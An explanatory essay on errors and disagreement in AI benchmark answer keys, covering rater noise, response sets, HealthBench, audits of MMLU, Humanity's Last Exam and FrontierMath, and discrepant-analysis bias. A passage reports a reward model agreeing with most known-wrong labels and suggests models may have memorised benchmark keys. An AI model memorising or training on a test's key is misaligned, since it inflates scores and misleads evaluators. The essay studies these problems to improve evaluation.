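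Stutz and colleagues tried to include this uncertainty in the score. They tested AI systems that identify skin conditions from photographs taken with ordinary cameras, choosing among 419 conditions. Several dermatologists had listed the possible diagnoses for each case in order of likelihood. Earlier evaluators gave a dermatologist's first choice a weight of 1, the second ½ and the third ⅓, then added up the weights for each condition and treated the condition with the highest total as the correct answer. Stutz and colleagues instead used a statistical model to generate 1,000 sets of probabilities for the conditions, all plausible given the dermatologists' lists. They scored each AI system against every set and averaged the results.

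Scoring against a single answer can hide a missed diagnosis, as one of their cases shows. Four of six dermatologists listed haemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, and five listed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The old weights put haemangioma narrowly first. One AI system included haemangioma among its three suggestions but left out melanoma, while another included both. Both would get full credit under the old key, but with the new method the first scored 70% on this case and the second scored 100%.

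The leading diagnosis was significantly uncertain in at least a quarter of the dataset's cases. A system's accuracy, measured by whether its three suggestions included the leading diagnosis, could vary by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable sets of probabilities. The ranking of the four systems also changed when they had to match the top two or three diagnoses exactly instead of only including the first. Grouping the conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty, but many cases remained unclear. This makes a measure such as "accuracy on high-risk cases" hard to define, because the experts' answers don't settle which cases are high-risk.

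The new scores depend on choices that the data don't determine. On the melanoma case, the weaker system scored 70% under one statistical model and 52% under another. The evaluator must also choose how much to trust the dermatologists, and the systems' accuracy falls as that trust decreases. Stutz and colleagues therefore report results for a range of trust levels. That seems right, although it is inconvenient for developers who want to advertise a single number.

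### Separating slips from settled opinions

Raters also disagree with themselves. Gordon and colleagues used this inconsistency to estimate how much of the disagreement between raters is error. They were trying to explain why classifiers for toxic comments and misinformation scored very well in tests but had a poor reputation with users.

Their method estimates each rater's primary label, the answer that the rater would give most often if asked the same question many times. Let p be the chance that a rater gives some other answer on a particular occasion. On yes-or-no items, a rater who answers twice will contradict the first answer if exactly one of the two is a slip, so the rate of self-contradiction is

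r = 2p(1 − p), which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

If raters contradict themselves on 18% of repeated items, p is 10%. The next step corrects the division of opinion on each item. If q is the share of raters who gave an answer, the estimated share who really hold that view is

q* = (q − p) / (1 − 2p)

or zero if the result is negative. With p at 10%, a comment that 30% of raters called toxic has a corrected share of 25%. If only 10% called it toxic, the corrected share is zero, and the method treats those votes as slips. The evaluator then scores the model against the corrected opinions, which is credit by share with an estimate of the noise removed.

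On a well-known dataset of toxic comments, classifiers had reached an AUC of 0.95 against the majority labels. Gordon and colleagues calculated that a hypothetical classifier that always predicted the majority label would reach only 0.73 against the corrected individual opinions. This classifier would score 1.0 against the majority labels, so changing the reference lowers its score by 0.27. Gordon and colleagues understate this effect when they describe it as a correction from 0.95 to 0.73, because those figures belong to different classifiers. Object recognition tasks needed little correction, so majority labels are adequate there.

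The method removes only inconsistent mistakes. If a rater misunderstands a question the same way every time, the method counts the mistake as a settled opinion. It also counts changed answers as noise, even when a rater changes their answer because they find both reasonable.

### When a rater would accept both answers

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study the case in which a single rater sees more than one answer as correct. Suppose two panels must say whether a comment is toxic, and both split evenly between yes and no. On the first panel, half the raters are sure that it is toxic and half are sure that it isn't. On the second, everyone thinks that either answer is defensible and picks one at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that it is impossible to tell from such votes how many raters would have accepted both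 answers, unless the instructions tell raters how to choose when both seem correct.

The evaluator can avoid the problem by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it when both answers are reasonable. Another solution is to let raters mark every answer they would accept, which the researchers call a response set. Whoever uses the ratings can then decide what to do with doubtful items. A children's website might remove any comment that is toxic on some reasonable reading, while a political forum might remove only those that are toxic on every reading.

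The researchers tested eight language models as automated judges on 11 rating tasks. On one toxicity task, Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed best with human raters who had to choose one answer, and Mistral Small came seventh. With response sets, which let raters choose more than one answer, Mistral Small came first, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 was 30% worse at reproducing human decisions about which comments to filter.

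The human response sets in this experiment were simulated. People had given only single answers, so the researchers assumed various probabilities that someone who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. They based the range of probabilities on the behaviour of the language models. The experiment shows that the choice of rating format can reverse a ranking under plausible assumptions, but not how often this happens with real raters. An evaluator can find out by asking people for both kinds of rating on a small sample. In the simulations, a sample of 100 items was enough to choose judges almost as well as with response sets for every item.

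### Doctors' disagreement in HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench tests how well models respond in conversations about health. A language model does most of the grading, marking responses against written criteria. To check this automated grader, OpenAI had doctors judge whether responses met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that agreement between doctors ranged from 55% to 75%, and that GPT-4.1 agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with each other.

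Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements, which cover 29,511 combinations of a conversation, a response and a criterion. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations. They judged that the response met the criterion 77% of the time, so they would agree about 65% of the time by chance, and the kappa is a little under 0.4.

For 94.1% of the combinations, only two doctors gave a judgment, so most of the disagreements are ties with no majority answer. Whatever an automated grader answers on a tie, it gets half a point if the evaluator gives credit in proportion to the share of doctors who agree with it, and a full point if the evaluator accepts either doctor's answer. These ties can't help distinguish a good grader from a bad one until a third doctor judges them.

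The study also has evidence on the causes of disagreement, from a separate exercise in which doctors had classified some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Combinations on which doctors disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

Real medical uncertainty made no difference to doctors' agreement, probably because doctors can agree that a response should admit that the evidence is unsettled. But when the conversation leaves out the patient's age or other illnesses, each doctor has to guess, and they guess differently. An evaluator who wants more agreement should therefore fill in missing details before removing medically contested topics.

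This would solve only part of the problem, because the type of uncertainty explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Differences between individual doctors, such as how lenient or strict they were, explained just 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. Most of the variation was specific to the case. Some of it may come from doctors' own inconsistency, but no doctor judged the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not measure how much. Repeating a few hundred cases with the same doctors would have made this possible.

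### Safety ratings from different groups

A panel of two or three people is too small to show whether answers differ between social groups. *DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced a much larger set of ratings to study this, on the grounds that work on AI safety had neglected differences between populations. In one part of the collection, according to *SimBench* (2025), 173 raters from the United States and India judged 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. Each question received 72 responses on average. In one conversation, the chatbot tells someone, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though," which some people would find considerate and others cold. Raters had to say whether replies like this were unsafe for any reason, and could answer "unsure."

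With this many ratings, an evaluator can check whether a majority key represents one group better than another. Suppose 36 people from each of two countries rate a reply, and 30% of the first group and 60% of the second call it unsafe. Overall, 45% call it unsafe, so the answer in the majority key is "safe". A model that answers "safe" is marked correct but agrees with only 40% of the second group. Reporting credit by share for each group would show this difference.

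Even 72 ratings of a reply are few for comparing groups of raters. With 36 people in each group, the difference between the two percentages has a standard error of about 11 points, so a gap of less than about 22 points on one reply could easily be due to chance. Dividing the raters further by age and gender leaves only a handful in each group. Comparisons between groups are therefore more reliable when averaged over many conversations than when based on a single reply.

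Group averages can also hide disagreement within a group. Gordon and colleagues cite research in which feminists, antiracism activists and amateur annotators labelled hate speech differently. They also cite a toxicity study in which women agreed with each other less than men did. If a dispute is about values, the evaluator has to decide whose opinions the score should reflect, such as those of a particular website's users, and report that choice with the score.

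### The dispute over cancer labels

In medicine, the boundary between two answers can determine whether a patient has an operation. In *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem*, Adamson and Welch (2019) object to training AI on tissue images that pathologists have sorted into "cancer" and "not cancer". Healthcare IT News quotes their view that there is "no single right answer" to what constitutes cancer. Patients need to know whether a tumour will cause harm, but a pathologist sees the tissue at only one moment. An AI system that learns from pathologists' consensus will apply their boundary quickly and consistently, even where it is doubtful. An answer key based on the same consensus would then mark those doubtful classifications as correct. In *AI Could Aid Cancer Diagnosis, but Caution Is Needed*, Adamson warns that such systems may find cancers that would never have harmed the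 patient.

Studies of breast biopsies support the claim that the boundary is unstable. Borgohain and Mariathas cite one in which pathologists' agreement was 75.3% overall but only 48% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. In another study, pathologists who saw the same case of atypia twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. If they had been split into two firm schools of thought, they would have repeated their diagnoses much more often, so many of them were probably unsure where the case belonged. An adjudicated answer key would still give each case a definite answer.

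Experts can also disagree about whether a lesion is melanoma, at least when they judge it from photographs. In the case from Stutz and colleagues, five of the six dermatologists considered melanoma possible, but only one named it alone as the most likely diagnosis.

Adamson and Welch propose training AI to recognise a category between cancer and not cancer. In a newspaper article, they argue that disagreement is useful to patients, because someone with an early-stage cancer should be more optimistic if pathologists disagreed about it than if they all thought it was obviously cancer.

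When experts split two to one on a diagnosis, doctors still have to decide on treatment, such as whether to remove a tumour. This is a good reason not to give them only a soft label, but a weaker reason to limit the key to two answers, since an intermediate category can have its own course of action, such as a second biopsy or closer monitoring. However, adding that category would replace one disputed boundary with two, and some patients would live with an uncertain diagnosis when they might have preferred a clear one.

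A soft label, which records the share of experts who chose each answer, can't establish where the boundary between diagnoses should be. If two-thirds of pathologists call a mole melanoma, that doesn't mean two-thirds of such moles would spread. Researchers would have to track patients over time to find out, but once a surgeon has removed a mole, nobody can observe whether it would have spread.

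## Auditing a finished key

Most faults in published keys are more ordinary than a disputed boundary between diagnoses, and a competent person can find them by reworking the questions. An audit is a systematic re-examination of a published key to find and count its errors. Auditors of three well-known AI benchmarks have reported faults in 6% to 42% of the items, and on one of these benchmarks, people had mistaken the faults for a limit on what models could do.

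### The procedure

An audit usually goes through these steps:

1. Choose the items. A random sample is enough to estimate the key error rate, but repairing the key means covering every item.
2. Have a qualified reviewer answer each item before seeing the keyed answer.
3. Record the kind of fault: an unclear question, no correct option, several correct options, or a wrong keyed answer.
4. Send the items on which reviewers disagree to another expert.
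5. Correct each faulty item, remove it, or mark it as unresolved.
6. Score the models again, and publish the old and new results with a list of the changes.

The precision of the estimated error rate depends on the sample size. If a share e of the key is wrong and reviewers check n random items, the standard error of their estimate is √(e(1 − e)/n). With 5% of the key wrong and 100 items checked, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so the estimate could easily fall anywhere between 1% and 9%. With 400 items, it would usually fall between 3% and 7%. Reviewers who find no errors in 100 random items can rule out only error rates above about 3%.

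Reviewers should answer each question before seeing the key's answer, because people who have seen an answer tend to find reasons for it. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) built this order into their instructions for annotators in *Are We Done with MMLU?*. The annotators decided whether the question was clear, then whether the options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and only then whether the key matched it. Answering first is not always practical. If a problem takes a specialist two days to solve, the reviewer will probably read the author's solution instead, and can easily miss a subtle mistake in it.

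Removing a faulty item is quick and safe, but it changes the test, since hard questions are more likely to have faults. Correcting the item keeps the test intact but works only if the reviewer's new answer is right. The evaluator can re-score the models' existing answers if the correction changes only the key, but has to run the models again if it changes the question.

### Finding suspects from the models' own answers

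MMLU has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, and few teams can afford to have experts read them all. A cheaper way to start is to look at which models got which questions right. Truong and colleagues begin with an assumption that anyone who reports a single average score already makes, that the total tells us everything the test can tell us about a model's ability. It follows mathematically that the chance of a correct answer must have a particular form, known as the Rasch model:

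P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(z − θ))

Here θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. The chance of a correct answer rises with ability on every question, so models that do well on the rest of the test should also do better on any given question. When they do worse, something may be wrong with the question. The table shows an invented example in which 40 models are sorted by total score into groups of ten. It gives the number of models in each group whose answer matched the key.

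| | Weakest ten | Third ten | Second ten | Strongest ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound question | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Wrongly keyed question | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

On the second question, most of the strong models gave the right answer, which the key marks as wrong, while some of the weak models guessed the keyed answer.

Truong and colleagues measure this in three ways: the correlation between a question and the total score, its average correlation with the other questions, and a version of that average that allows for chance variation. They first tried the measures on 997 questions from GSM8K, the arithmetic benchmark, of which earlier reviewers had marked 88 as invalid. All three beat simpler methods, such as looking for questions on which the models' answers vary most, but none found every invalid question. The researchers then applied the measures to nine benchmarks and had experts inspect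 the questions with the most suspicious patterns. On the benchmark where this worked best, 84% of the inspected questions had real flaws. In a random sample of the GSM8K questions, about 9% would be invalid.

They also had a language model review the suspect questions first and write a short justification, so that the expert only has to check its reasoning. This saves time but loses the advantage of a reviewer who answers before seeing anyone else's view. The statistics can also flag sound questions. If a benchmark mixes two skills, and models good at one tend to be poor at the other, a sound question can correlate negatively with the total score.

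### A ceiling for each question

The Rasch model belongs to item response theory, a family of methods that exam designers use to estimate people's abilities and the properties of questions together. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a more flexible member of the family:

P(match) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The parameter b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The floor, c, is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, for instance by guessing. The ceiling, d, is the chance that an extremely strong model does. On a sound question, d should be close to 1, however hard the question is. If the key is wrong, stronger models match it less often, and d falls towards zero.

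Land and Bikel first estimate the models' abilities from questions that behave normally. Holding those estimates fixed, they fit a curve to each question twice, once with the ceiling forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0. With the ceiling at 0, the curve slopes downwards from c to 0. If this curve fits the models' answers better than the rising one, they flag the question as suspect. They rank the flagged questions by the size of the difference in fit.

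They ran this on 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, after setting aside about 1,800 items on which the models' answers were uninformative. The method flagged 874 items. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% had a wrong label, and 81% of all the flagged items were either wrong or had no clear best answer. Only 3% of unflagged items had such faults, but there were over 18,000 unflagged items, so that comes to roughly 550 faults, compared with about 710 among the flagged items. An auditor who checked only the flagged items would have missed more than two in five of the faults.

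These precision figures may be too high, because GPT-5.4, rather than a person, decided which labels were wrong by weighing the judgements of several strong models. The detector also relies on strong models, so if they share a misconception, a correct label flagged as wrong could count as a success. Land and Bikel also treated every question in GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, as correctly keyed for this purpose, since judging them takes expertise. The 95% is most believable for errors that anyone can see, such as a keyed answer about business etiquette in Japan that includes the advice that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

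Simply counting how many models disagree with the key works almost as well as a statistical method for finding errors. Ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key gave 91.5% precision in the top 200. But neither method can catch a mistake that the strong models share with the key, because the item then looks sound.

The flagged items can also expose a model that has learned the key. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which scores chatbot replies and did very well on one of the benchmarks, agreed with 78% of the labels that Land and Bikel had identified as wrong. Similar models agreed with 38%. Skywork's model may have trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. It's impossible to tell which from the answers alone, but either would inflate the model's score.

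### MMLU-Redux

Gema and colleagues did not rely on suspects. They drew 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and 14 experts went through all 5,700, tracing them to their original sources where they could. The result is called MMLU-Redux. More than 9% of the sampled questions had a fault, but the researchers' estimate for MMLU as a whole is 6.49%. The sample gives every subject equal weight, while the subjects differ in size, so the overall rate has to be a weighted average:

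overall rate = sum over subjects of (questions in subject / all questions) × (error rate in subject)

As the weighted figure is lower, the faults must be more common in the smaller subjects.

Virology had the highest fault rate, at 57% of the sampled questions. About a third of the sampled questions had a wrong keyed answer, and many of the other faulty ones were unclear. One keyed answer is to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. Many of the wrong answers are to easy questions, such as what a pandemic is, so the researchers suspect that something went wrong when the questions were extracted from a textbook.

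Other subjects have different problems. In college chemistry, some questions spanned several lines in the original, and part of the question became option A while option D was lost. In one formal logic question, the key marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong, though they mean the same thing. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that is missing. For some questions about global facts, reputable sources contradict each other, so the auditors had no firm answer to replace the old one.

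Excluding the faulty questions raised scores sharply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on virology before the audit and 91% on the questions without faults, and the other nine models in the comparison rose by similar amounts. The effect on rankings is much harder to interpret. Gema and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B went from 16th place in virology to first, but it was 16th on a public leaderboard of more than 50 models and first among only ten. It had been eighth among those ten. Only 43 of the sampled virology questions were free of faults, so one answer changes a model's score by 2.3 percentage points. Llama got 40 right and tied for first with three other models, while the last of the ten got 37.

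Removing faulty questions can't explain why GPT-4's score on human sexuality fell from 91% to 43%. If GPT-4 got 91 of 100 questions right, it made nine mistakes. Even with all nine still counted, its score would fall to 43% only if about 16 questions remained, so the researchers would have had to drop the other 84. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 37% to 94%. The "before" and "after" scores probably come from separate runs that also differed in prompting or grading.

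Models usually did worse on the faulty questions, but in professional law and formal logic they did as well or better. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the key. That is possible, but a model can still find the keyed answer to many faulty questions without having memorised it. For example, a law question that does not name a jurisdiction counts as faulty, yet a model that assumes American law will still match the key.

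### Three error rates for Humanity's Last Exam

The harder a benchmark is, the fewer people can check it. Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, has 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge in many subjects. In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, estimated that 29 ± 3.7% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were wrong. The exam's makers then did their own check and estimated 18%.

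In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam. Outside experts judged each question, its keyed answer and the accompanying explanation. Several AI models also tried each question eight times, to show where their answers differed from the key. In-house experts then decided on each question. If a question looked repairable, two independent teams each proposed a correction, and another expert chose one or combined the two.

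| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 668 | 26.7% |
| Revised, then accepted | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Left uncertain | 689 | 27.6% |

Some of the revised questions needed only a better explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, and other questions are uncertain because nobody available could settle them, so the table doesn't show that 73% of the exam is faulty. In physics, engineering and the humanities, most of the answers that the experts did not accept outright were unresolved rather than wrong.

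The published scores allow a better estimate. If the questions with a changed wording or answer make up a share w of the test, and scores on the rest stay the same, then

rise on the whole test = w × rise on the changed questions

GPT-5.2 rose by 9.95 points on the whole test and 38.04 points on the changed questions, so w is about 26%. Four of the other six models for which Zhai and colleagues give full figures also come out at 26%, and the remaining two at 24% and 29%. So the audit altered something that affects the score in roughly a quarter of the questions. (These results cover only questions without images.)

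That is much closer to the two earlier figures than 73% is. The match with FutureHouse's figure may be closer still in biology and medicine, where 38.2% of the questions not accepted unchanged had an invalid answer. If those subjects had the same share of accepted questions as the whole exam, which is a guess, about 28% of all their answers would be wrong.

The makers' 18% is still well below FutureHouse's range of roughly 25% to 33%, so sampling error in FutureHouse's figure is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A difference in the burden of proof may explain it. A company with a literature-search agent is well placed to find a paper that contradicts an answer, whereas an expert who re-reads the question may accept its author's reasoning despite the paper. Zhai and colleagues set a third standard by accepting a question only if they had positive evidence that it was sound. This rule is sensible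 for a benchmark that will rank models, but it means the number of rejected questions can't be used as an error rate.

One of their corrections concerns a question about speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts words and another accepts or rejects them. The question asks what fraction of the words the second model accepts if the two models are the same. The old answer was "less than 1", because the hardware rounds the two calculations slightly differently. The new answer is exactly 1, because in theory the probabilities are identical. The new answer is better for a question about the algorithm, but an engineer who had watched the system run could defend the old one.

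| | Whole test, old | Whole test, revised | Changed questions, old | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The models' ranking on the whole test did not change, but on the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third to first. The old key had also made the models look more overconfident than they were. On those questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28.

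Some of these gains may be overstated. The people and models repairing a question could see what AI models had answered, and an unsure repairer may lean towards an answer that several models gave. There is no sign that the researchers, who work at Alibaba, favoured the company's own Qwen models. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points on the whole test, slightly less than the average gain.

### FrontierMath and the problems out of reach

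FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days. Most answers are large numbers or complicated expressions, so a program can grade them and a guess has less than a 1% chance of success. Mathematicians reviewed every problem before its release, but second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20 (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024).

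Epoch AI, the research group that runs the FrontierMath benchmark, later gave its original estimate as 7%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) examines how many problems models could solve if they had many tries. It covers the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the easier part of the benchmark. GPT-5 solved 29% in a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, from 5.4 points at first to 1.5 at the end, so the total looked likely to level off below 50%. Across all the runs Epoch had on file, models solved 165 of the problems, or 57%, at least once.

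Epoch then guessed that endless repetition would raise the pool to at most 70%. It attributed 10 percentage points of the remaining 30 to errors in the benchmark, which it considered cautious because it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems. That left about 20% of FrontierMath that was probably beyond the models available at the time.

In June 2026, Epoch released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the numbers of corrections and removals:

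| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the old version | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Unchanged | 172 | 31 |

In Tiers 1–3, the unchanged problems make up 57% of the old version, which is also the share of problems solved by at least one model as of October 2025. The match is partly a coincidence. Models had probably solved some of the problems that Epoch later corrected and failed some that were sound all along, and Epoch's figures don't include how many of the unsolved problems had errors. But 125 private problems were unsolved and at least 118 private problems had errors, so errors could account for nearly all the unsolved problems. The October calculation had allowed for 29.

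The method could not have revealed this, because a problem with a wrong key looks the same as one that is too hard. As a check, Epoch AI had let GPT-5 try ten unsolved problems another 100 times each, and it was never marked correct. A model would get that result whether it couldn't solve a problem or solved it every time and was marked wrong.

The answers marked wrong can help distinguish a model's failure from a problem with the question or key. A model that can't solve a problem will usually give a different number on each attempt. When the answer is this hard to guess, several models that independently give the same number, different from the key's, have almost certainly found either an error in the key or another reading of the question. This happened on one of the public problems. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the problem statement contained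 an error, and several models had been answering 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as written.

It is less clear why the early reviews found so few errors. Each problem could take days to solve, so reviewers may have checked the authors' solutions instead of solving the problems themselves. They also couldn't rely on patterns in models' answers to find errors, because the best models in 2024 solved less than 2% of the benchmark and their answers gave almost no evidence about the key. Some of the 42% may also be faults that the first reviewers would not have counted.

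### What changed in the scores

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose in the new version and that model rankings stayed similar. The basic formula for measured accuracy predicts this pattern when answers are nearly impossible to guess.

One model's score on Tier 4 reportedly rose from 35% to 73%. The lower figure fits GPT-5.5, for which OpenAI had reported 35.4% on the old version, or 17 of the 48 private problems. The new version has 41 private problems in Tier 4, and 73% of those is 30. If the model is GPT-5.5, the repairs can't explain the whole rise. Even if all 17 problems it had solved stayed in the new version, and it went from failing all 12 corrected problems to solving them all, it would have solved only 29. At least one more success must have come from luck or different settings, and the repairs probably account for fewer than 12.

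Later scores suggest that few wrong answers remain in the repaired key. By the end of September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol had solved every private problem in Tier 4, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which takes its figures from Epoch's data. A model is very unlikely to match a wrong 12-digit number by accident. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to part of it, so its own models' scores are weaker evidence, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 95% a week earlier.

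### Errors in the key and errors in the grader

In January 2026, before the large revision, Epoch fixed two Tier 4 problems whose scores were wrong for different reasons. In one, the key was correct but the grading program had an error. Epoch regraded the models' saved answers, and five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 gained a point. In the other, the problem statement had an error, so the old answers were useless and Epoch had to run the models again on the corrected problem. Only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it.

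With 48 private problems, each one is worth 2.1 percentage points, enough to reorder close competitors. To save effort, Epoch re-ran the second problem only on models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. This was reasonable because weaker models were unlikely to solve it, but it meant the correction could only help models that were already doing well.

An auditor can separate errors in the key from errors in the grading program by having someone compare a sample of model answers with the key by hand, without seeing the program's verdicts. If the person and the program disagree about whether an answer matches the key, the program needs checking. If they agree that it doesn't match but the model's answer still looks right, the key needs checking.

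### When the auditor is wrong

An audit replaces one set of judgements with another, which can also be wrong. Three annotators in the MMLU audit examined some of the same subjects independently. Their kappa on whether a question had any fault was 1.0 in formal logic and 0.95 in college chemistry, but 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. If two annotators each find faults in 57% of virology questions, a kappa of 0.67 means that they disagree on about one question in six. The 57% figure is therefore uncertain, though no plausible correction would make virology a good test.

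AI auditors can do much worse when there is no fact to check. HH-RLHF is a public collection of paired chatbot replies, with a label showing which reply a person preferred. In a 2026 re-check of these labels, any two AI arbitrators agreed on only 60–68% of the pairs. If each pair has one right label, at least one arbitrator is wrong whenever two disagree, so their average error rate is at least 16% at 68% agreement and at least 20% at 60% agreement. If many pairs have no right label, the arbitrators had no basis for correcting them. Either way, a single arbitrator's list of "errors" would reflect the arbitrator as much as the people who labelled the data.

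False alarms matter most when the key is mostly correct. Suppose 5% of the answers in a 1,000-item benchmark are wrong, and auditors catch 80% of the errors but also object to 5% of the correct answers. They will flag 40 real errors and about 48 correct answers, and so report an error rate of almost 9%. If they replaced every flagged answer, the new key would have 58 wrong answers, up from 50.

Auditors can measure their own error rate by mixing in some items known to be sound and others with a deliberate mistake, without telling the reviewers which they are. They can also have a second reviewer repeat a random share of the work, including items that the first reviewer passed. If an item remains in doubt, it is better to mark it uncertain, as Zhai and colleagues do, than to force a correction. The old version should stay available, as it does for FrontierMath, so that anyone who disagrees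 with a correction can see what it replaced.

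## The bias from re-checking only disputed answers

Auditors who can't re-examine a whole key often check only the items on which the model and the key disagree. These items include every correct answer that the key marked as wrong, but none of the mistakes that the model and the key share. An evaluator who corrects only the disputed answers and recalculates the score is therefore likely to overstate the model's accuracy.

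Medical researchers call this method discrepant analysis. A laboratory runs the new test and a comparison method on every specimen, then runs a confirmatory test only where the two results differ (Lipman and Astles, 1998, *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*).

### How a perfect re-check inflates a score

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no items, and both the model and the key make some mistakes.

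| | Key right | Key wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 850 | 50 |
| Model wrong | 50 | 50 |

The model is right on 900 of the 1,000 items, so its true accuracy is 90%. Its measured accuracy is also 90%, because it matches the key on the 850 items where both are right and the 50 where both give the same wrong answer. An expert who never makes mistakes re-checks the 100 disagreements and finds that the key was wrong on 50 of them. The evaluator corrects the key, and the model's score rises to 95%. This is five points too high, because the 50 shared errors still count as correct.

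Re-checking only the disputed answers can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse, so the score can't fall. The FDA points out that even a coin flip would improve the apparent agreement. In this example, flipping a coin for each of the 100 disputed items would turn about half of them into agreements and produce the same 95% as the perfect expert.

If s is the share of items on which the model and the key are both wrong, and k is the share on which only the key is wrong, then for yes-or-no items

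measured accuracy = true accuracy + s − k

score after a perfect re-check = true accuracy + s

The original score contains two errors that partly cancel, and the re-check removes only the one that lowers the score. The re-check therefore brings the score closer to the truth only if k is more than twice s. In the FDA's example of 220 people, the older method alone was wrong on eight (k) and both methods were wrong on seven (s). Re-checking only the disputed results, known as discrepant analysis, raises the agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%, although the new test's true accuracy is 96.4%.

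The bias is small on tests with long numerical answers, where shared errors are rare. It can be larger on yes-or-no questions, where any two wrong answers match.

Re-checking disagreements with a reliable standard does show whether the model or the key is right more often, but according to the FDA, it can't show how much more often. In the agency's example, the older method made 15 mistakes and the new test made 8. Both counts include seven cases that the two got wrong together, which a re-check of disagreements would miss. The nine disagreements alone, of which the new test won eight, would make it look as if the older method made eight times as many mistakes, when it made fewer than twice as many.

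### The dispute over chlamydia tests

In the 1990s, researchers used discrepant analysis to evaluate new tests that detect chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection, by amplifying the bacteria's DNA. Their usual reference was cell culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacteria from a specimen. Culture misses some infections, so when a DNA test was positive and culture was negative, the DNA test could well be right. Researchers ran further tests on these specimens and reclassified the confirmed ones as infected.

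In the *Lancet* article *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, Hadgu (1996) argued that the method biases estimates of sensitivity and specificity upwards, even when the test that settles the disagreements is perfect. Hadgu also argued that researchers should not use the method to evaluate diagnostic tests.

*Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (1998), the most substantial defence of discrepant analysis, compared the method's bias with the bias from trusting culture alone. For specificity, discrepant analysis had a small bias, generally less than that of culture. For sensitivity, the result depended critically on whether culture ever gave false positives.

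An invented example shows how both sides could be right. Of 1,000 women, 100 have chlamydia. Culture detects 70 of them and gives no false positives. The DNA test detects 90% of the infections that culture detects and 90% of those it misses, and it wrongly flags nine of the 900 uninfected women.

| | Sensitivity of the DNA test | Specificity of the DNA test |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 90.0% | 99.0% |
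| Measured against culture | 90.0% | 96.1% |
| After discrepant analysis | 92.8% | 99.0% |

Culture misses 30 infections, and the DNA test finds 27 of them. Those 27 look like false alarms until the extra tests confirm them, so discrepant analysis corrects the DNA test's estimated specificity. But both tests miss the other three infections. Because the tests agree, those three women are not re-checked and still count as uninfected, which makes the DNA test's estimated sensitivity too high.

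Now suppose that culture also gives nine false positives and the DNA test correctly clears all nine women. Researchers who re-test only the specimens that the DNA test flagged will not find these errors, and will count them as nine infections that the DNA test missed. The sensitivity after discrepant analysis drops to 84.9%, which is too low. Culture errors in 1% of uninfected women have lowered the estimate by about eight points.

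The defence is sound for specificity when the reference mostly errs by missing infections. To use the same defence, an AI evaluator needs evidence that the answer key also errs mostly in one direction and that the model seldom makes the same errors. That evidence is hard to get without checking some of the answers on which the model and the key agree.

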